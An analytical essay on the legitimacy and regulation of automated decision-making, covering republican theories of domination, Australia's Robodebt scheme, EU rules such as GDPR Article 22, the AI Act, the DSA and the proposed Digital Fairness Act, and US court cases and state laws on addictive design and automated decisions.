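Republican philosophers give a different reason why good decisions may not be enough. "Republican" here refers to a theory of freedom, not to a party or to the absence of a monarch. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, describes freedom as not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates this with a slave whose master rarely interferes. The slave may learn to please the master and so face even less interference, but does not become freer, because the master can still interfere at any time. Republicans call this condition domination, and it exists whenever someone has uncontrolled power over another person, even if they never use it.

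Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that developers of advertising and social media algorithms can influence users who have little power to hold them to account. If a government let software decide benefit claims with no possibility of appeal, claimants would be in a similar position even if the decisions were excellent.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, use republican ideas to argue for automation. An official with discretion can refuse a permit out of spite, whereas software that applies a fixed rule has no will of its own and isn't affected by hunger or mood. But someone still chooses the rule, and a minister who can secretly change one number in the software may have more power over applicants than a thousand officials who each decide separately. As Hamilton explains, Sparks and Jayaram accept that automation reduces domination only under the right conditions.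 For example, if a bank automates its lending, its officials must be answerable to citizens so that customers can challenge the decisions.

Republican political theorists disagree about when power counts as controlled. On one account, it is enough that power follows reliable rules that everyone knows, and automating a published rule could meet this standard well. On another, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly, so they would also need a way to change the rule.

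### Human officials, courts and central banks

Many people object that human reasoning is opaque too. An official may sincerely give one reason for refusing a claim while acting on another. Lazar replies that public explanations don't depend on reading anyone's mind. An official can show which rule applied, what evidence was on file and how the office decided similar cases. An automated system should keep the same kinds of record and log which version of the software made each decision. Where officials provide none of this, replacing them with equally unaccountable software may not make things worse, but it would be better to require reasons for decisions made by either.

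Legislatures also delegate decisions to courts and central banks, whose work most citizens can't follow in detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, whose discretion does not reduce people's freedom provided the bank is answerable for pursuing publicly understood goals by permitted means. This is a serious problem for Danaher if he expects every citizen to understand how public bodies decide. He replies that dependence on experts is a compromise rather than something to cherish, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

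The comparison supports automated decisions only if they come with similar controls. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England publishes the minutes of its interest-rate meetings and how each member voted. Judges give written reasons, higher courts can overturn them, and legislatures can usually change the law for later cases. An automated benefits system would need a publicly stated aim, reasons that claimants could dispute, and a body with the time and power to overturn its decisions. The government would also have to authorise any power the supplier gained. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that when American courts adopted the COMPAS risk score, its developer, Northpointe, gained influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state.

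The best argument for automated rule may be that voters can authorise it and later withdraw their authorisation. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about this approach but more doubtful about individual consent, because people often can't understand or avoid the systems that decide about them. Voters also need to know what they are authorising. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that explanations and published code can leave the public dependent on AI experts and officials, and recommends forms of explanation that help the public scrutinise those in power. A majority could also vote for a system that mistreats a minority, so people would still need individual rights.

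The power to withdraw authorisation must also work in practice. Suppose a party wins an election on a promise to scrap an automated benefits system, then learns that the supplier owns the only usable copy of the records and that claimants would go unpaid for a year. Any organisation that wants to be able to take back a function needs trained staff and a tested alternative, and the benefits agency would also need to own its records. The cost of these precautions should count against the savings from automation.

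### What Robodebt shows about accountability

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how people can have a right to appeal without being able to stop a faulty system. The government used software to compare the income benefit claimants had reported with their annual tax records. When the two didn't match and the claimant didn't provide further details, the software often divided the year's income equally between 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

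Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed a benefit for the other half. The annual income was A$26,000, so the average was A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software would reduce each payment by:

0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450

Over 13 fortnights, this would produce a debt of A$5,850, although the person owed nothing.

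Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled against such debts in individual cases. The department did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, but it kept using the method for other people. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to repay about A$720 million. A royal commission later condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal.

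Lazar uses Robodebt to show why officials must be able to explain which rules their systems apply. The case supports his argument more than it supports Danaher's concern about incomprehensible systems, because the calculation was simple enough to do by hand. The tribunal's rulings also show that correcting individual decisions is not enough if nobody makes the agency correct the system. Courts and public inquiries eventually held the government to account, but only after people had been receiving false debts for years.

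Officials could have made the same unlawful calculations without software, but much more slowly. At its height, the scheme sent about 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as staff had previously sent in a year. Automation therefore made the lack of prompt accountability much more harmful.

But Robodebt can't show that good automated decisions are illegitimate, because its decisions were bad. Someone who thinks only results matter would condemn it as readily as Danaher or Lazar would.

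### A cleaner test

A cleaner test would need a system that makes better decisions than officials do, under lawful rules and without treating any group worse, and an independent way to check those decisions. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, asks whether AI could improve the rule of law by deciding appeals. The question is important, but appeals would make a difficult first test because good judges can disagree about the right answer in a hard case. Eligibility for a travel pass would be easier to test, if a panel could examine a random sample of applicants and establish who qualified.

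Suppose two regions each use the same software to decide 100,000 applications a year. It makes 2,000 mistakes a year in each region, where officials used to make 6,000. In one region, applicants can obtain reasons, a tribunal can overturn decisions, and the elected council can replace the software with trained staff within a month. In the other, nobody can do any of this. Suppose also that nobody in the first region uses these powers for the first year, so the results in both regions are initially identical.

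People who care only about results would see no difference between the regions during that year. Republicans would say that people in the second region were already less free. Lazar would probably also object to the second region, because its residents could not check whether officials were using their power properly. He accepts that patients may reasonably choose a treatment nobody can explain if trials show it works best, but adds that patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. A council that saves money whenever it refuses a pass has different interests from the applicants.

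A survey could show whether people in each region accepted the system, but not whether they were right to. A real trial could test whether accountability improves later decisions. For example, the council could change the eligibility rules, and researchers could measure how long each region took to notice and correct the resulting mistakes, using invented applications so that nobody lost a pass. If the second region took longer, even people who care only about results would have a reason to want explanations for decisions, appeals and a working alternative. If both regions did equally well for years, people would still disagree about whether residents of the second had lost anything by being unable to question or remove a system that treated them well.

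## Laws on automated decisions and manipulative design

European Union law already gives people some of the rights that residents of the second region lack, such as the right to dispute certain automated decisions and have a person reconsider them. But most of these rules deal with one decision, one product or one company at a time. If Premise 4 is true, the shared loss could still occur even with everyone obeying them.

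### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let people ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

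Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person involved has the authority and competence to change the result. A bank therefore can't avoid the article just by having an employee sign each refusal. In another case, the German credit agency SCHUFA had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described the method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that Article 22 didn't apply to its scoring because the bank had made the decision.

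In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender could not explain a score it had bought, and SCHUFA, which produced the score and could explain it, would not have to. In 2025, the court ruled on a case in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. It held that people must receive an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. Lazar thinks officials owe the public a similar explanation.

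Under the SCHUFA judgment, a system can in effect make a decision that a person signs. But it is hard to measure how strongly a lender relies on a score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. Loan officers might have refused many of the same people anyway, just as the judge in Wisconsin often agreed with a risk score without having seen it. To tell whether a score influenced lenders or they simply agreed with it, a court would need to know what lenders decide without the score.

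The judgment also partly addresses combined effects, because it applies to a supplier that many lenders share. If an error in one credit file leads five lenders to refuse an applicant, the applicant can challenge the agency instead of disputing each refusal. However, each applicant still has to discover the error and complain, and Article 22 does not require anyone to count how many creditworthy applicants all five lenders reject.

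Article 22 had not changed by early December 2026, though the European Commission had proposed rewriting it a year earlier. According to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A bank could then automate loan refusals without having to show that loan officers couldn't make those decisions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the EU's data protection bodies want to keep the prohibition in principle.

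The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems to have moved towards their view. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reports that the Council's May draft restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and kept the sentence about contracts only in a recital, which explains the law but lacks the force of an article. Barczentewicz, who favours looser rules, considers this a missed chance to make the law clearer. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its own in February, and the two must then negotiate a final text.

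### The ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. A system breaks this rule only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Technique: It uses subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Distortion: Its objective or its effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
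- Changed decision: Someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- Harm: The decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's weakness due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only when the system distorts behaviour and causes significant harm, but the system does not have to use a manipulative technique.

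The exercise feed from the earlier examples would be lawful, because it makes its user healthier. The shop's software, which learned to send offers at three in the morning, is harder to classify. The ban does not require the shop to have intended harm, and under the Commission's 2025 guidelines it may also cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training. This makes the ban broader than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires intention. But the ban requires significant harm, and a few regretted purchases probably don't qualify, so the shop would be at risk mainly if its customers got into serious financial trouble.

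Under the AI Act, harm can be added up over time, so a thousand offers from one shop could count together. If twenty shops each sent fifty, the customer might lose as much money, but each shop's software would be responsible for only a small part of the loss. The condition that a system changed a person's decision is also difficult to prove, because a randomised experiment can show that a feed shifted a group's opinions without showing whose opinions it changed.

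The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models come closer to addressing combined effects. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can spread widely as other companies build products on the same model. A code of practice published in July 2025, which several large developers have signed, lists four such risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not list the gradual loss of skills or variety.

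### Human oversight and its critics

The AI Act relies heavily on human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess job applicants, borrowers and people claiming benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with enough training, competence, authority and support.

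These duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them. The legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the amendment as in force since 27 July 2026. Barczentewicz gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that people often can't provide the oversight that laws of this kind require. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares the assumptions behind 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He found little reason to expect overseers to catch a system's errors reliably, and some reason to expect them to introduce new ones. He argues that the policies also do harm, because the promise of oversight helps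 governments justify flawed algorithms and shifts blame for failures onto frontline staff, away from the agency that bought the system and the company that made it.

Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency proposes. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and a democratic body would have to approve them.

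The judges' overrides in the mid-Atlantic city partly support him, but a few judges outperformed the tool, so oversight can work with the right people and information. Telling overseers about automation bias probably won't be enough. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that the bias affects both experts and novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

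One reply is that human overseers serve purposes beyond catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person may also take responsibility for a decision, treat the people affected with respect, slow the process down or take over if the system fails. A benefits officer who never makes decisions more accurate may still give claimants a real hearing. This is a good reason not to judge oversight by error rates alone, but it also supports Green's demand that an agency explain what the overseer is for. Crootof and colleagues themselves criticise laws that add a person without explaining that person's role.

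In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux suggests designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He recommends measures such as fixed terms, group decisions and outside scrutiny of overseers. These are familiar ways to restrain officials, but there is little evidence yet that they make people better at overseeing AI. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

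Even excellent oversight of individual decisions can miss a fault that many organisations share. An overseer at each of the five lenders would see only that lender's refusals, which might all look reasonable. Green's proposal has the same limit if each agency makes its case separately.

### European rules for feeds

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommendation systems use and why some count more than others. If users can change these criteria, the platform must explain how. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed would usually meet this requirement.

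The option of a feed without profiling is of little use if an app keeps switching it off. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed on Facebook and Instagram, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept returning people to the profiled one. Even a lasting choice may not undo the algorithm's influence on people who, as in the X experiment, already follow accounts it showed them.

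The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to fundamental rights and public health, and to take steps to reduce them. An effect too small to matter for one user could therefore matter legally if it occurred across a country's population. But each platform assesses only its own services, so none has to study what happens to people who use several platforms. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project, objects that the DSA still does not directly address design that serves engagement in harmful ways.

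The Commission has nevertheless used the DSA against what it calls addictive design. In 2024, TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, and the Commission made that commitment legally binding. In February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law through features including endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that, in its proceedings against Snapchat, the Commission is also examining features that encourage compulsive use.

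### The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 law on unfair commercial practices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), neither Parliament nor the Council has taken a position on the proposal. If they adopt it in its present form, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force, and the Commission will be able to fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

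The proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA already has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that other laws cover. The new rule would apply to every business that sells to EU consumers through an online interface. It lists ten practices that would always be illegal, including fake notifications, false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras, and repeated requests to reverse a decision. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

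Unlike case-by-case judgement, a list like this doesn't require regulators to prove that each trick harmed anyone. It also doesn't put a company at a disadvantage for obeying, because its competitors must obey too, as with the limits on lorry drivers' hours. But the list only covers recognisable tricks, not a ranking model that has learned when someone is most likely to argue.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could therefore protect people's time and attention even when they buy nothing. The proposal also recognises that circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. But the circumstances must be serious enough to impair the person's judgement, so it is uncertain whether the shop's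 sleepless customers would qualify.

The main remedy for features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain interactions with AI, is an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at EDRi, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that this leaves too much to users. The Commission considered requiring companies to keep such features off until users turned them on, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, which annoyed people so much that companies could blame the law. Companies might also cite the off switch as a defence when regulators accuse them of manipulation.

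The criticism is persuasive, because someone who finds it hard to stop scrolling is poorly placed to look for a setting that would help. Domínguez de Olazábal also points out that 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features off by default. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it excludes everyone who opposed action.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects to the whole category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could equally describe books or television (ITIF, 2026). The objection to "excessive" is fair, because the word needs a standard to measure use against. But a feature can do harm without causing a disorder, for example by keeping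 people on a platform longer than they want, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Researchers could test this by asking users how long they had meant to stay.

The Digital Fairness Act would also regulate AI agents that act for consumers, according to *Navigating the EU's Digital Fairness Act*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. The final text will need to settle who counts as the target of manipulation. If a seller rewrites a product page to exploit an agent's tendency to accept the first offer, it deceives software rather than a person. The general ban might still apply, since it also covers interfaces that materially distort consumers' economic behaviour in other ways, but the consumer may never have seen the page.

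The KIDS Act, a separate law to protect minors online, is also only a proposal, which the Commission made on 17 September 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The two laws would depend on each other. For example, the Digital Fairness Act would ban loot boxes (paid game items with random contents) for under-18s but leave methods of checking age to the KIDS Act.

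### Courts and states in America

The United States has no federal law comparable to Article 22 or the DSA, so courts and state legislatures have made most of the law in this area. The main obstacles to suing social media companies over addictive design are the First Amendment, which protects speech and may cover some ranking decisions, and Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects platforms from liability for publishing what their users post.

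In November 2023, a federal judge in California applied Section 230 feature by feature in a large group of cases brought on behalf of young users. She allowed claims about features such as weak parental controls and accounts that are hard to delete, but not claims about algorithms that promote addictive engagement. State courts have heard similar cases. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in the state's child safety case.

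The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the platforms' design harmed one person. Such claims suit severe harm, but nobody could bring one over a feed's tiny average effect on hostility between political parties. Thousands of claims from injured individuals could still make a design too expensive to keep.

California and New York have passed laws that require platforms to get a parent's consent before using the personal data of someone under 18 to select posts for their feed. NetChoice, an industry association, challenged California's law, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court blocked only a rule about displaying likes. California's law requires companies to begin checking users' ages in January 2027. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules, which she proposed in September 2025. Unlike the switch in the Digital Fairness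 Act, these laws change the default feed for minors.

California has also adopted regulations on automated decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and healthcare. From January 2027, businesses must tell people before using such technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

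This definition of human involvement requires more than a signature, and is similar to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's test of whether a reviewer can contest the output. Green's criticism still applies, because a business need not show that the person's involvement improves anything. The definition also seems narrower than the SCHUFA judgment, which can apply to the supplier of a score even when a bank's employee makes the final decision. Colorado's legislature passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed its start the following year.

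### Rules aimed at combined effects

An auditor who examined a shared system across all its customers could find patterns that separate audits of each customer would miss, such as applicants rejected by every employer. Bommasani and colleagues were able to count such applicants in their study of pymetrics, which shows that this kind of audit is feasible when the supplier keeps the records. A regulator, like the researchers, would still struggle to tell which rejections were mistakes.

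Audits can lead companies to improve. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that facial analysis software from three companies misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women 21 to 35 per cent of the time. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions, the error rates had fallen to between 2 and 17 per cent. Two companies not in the first audit had rates of about 23 and 31 per cent. This suggests publicity helped, although the companies were not chosen at random. The errors were also easy to define, unlike a gradual loss of skill or variety.

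Audit laws also need enforcement. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Employers could decide whether the law covered their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it. The audits compare selection rates by sex and ethnicity, so they would not show whether every employer was rejecting the same people.

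Researchers with access to platforms' data could find out which combined effects exist. Since October 2025, officially vetted researchers have been able to ask the largest platforms for internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. The Commission has also enforced an older duty to share public data, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. These rules don't let researchers change users' feeds, so large experiments would still need a platform's cooperation or a new law.

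The EU already limits dependence on single suppliers in finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must consider whether they rely too heavily on one technology supplier and plan how they would leave it. EU authorities also supervise suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. They identify these suppliers partly by how many firms depend on them, so the rule explicitly covers the combined effect of many separate contracts. Such rules would also have helped the government in the earlier example, which could not replace its benefits system for a year. There has been little time to learn how well the exit plans work.

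The financial rules mainly cover systems that stop working, whereas monoculture causes harm while systems are running normally. The evidence for extending such limits to shared errors comes mostly from modelling. In the lender example, a single independent method made total exclusion much rarer. But a rule that only required several suppliers might achieve little if their models shared the same errors, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest they often would. A regulator could instead give the competing systems the same past applications, with known outcomes where possible, and measure how often they wrongly reject the same people.
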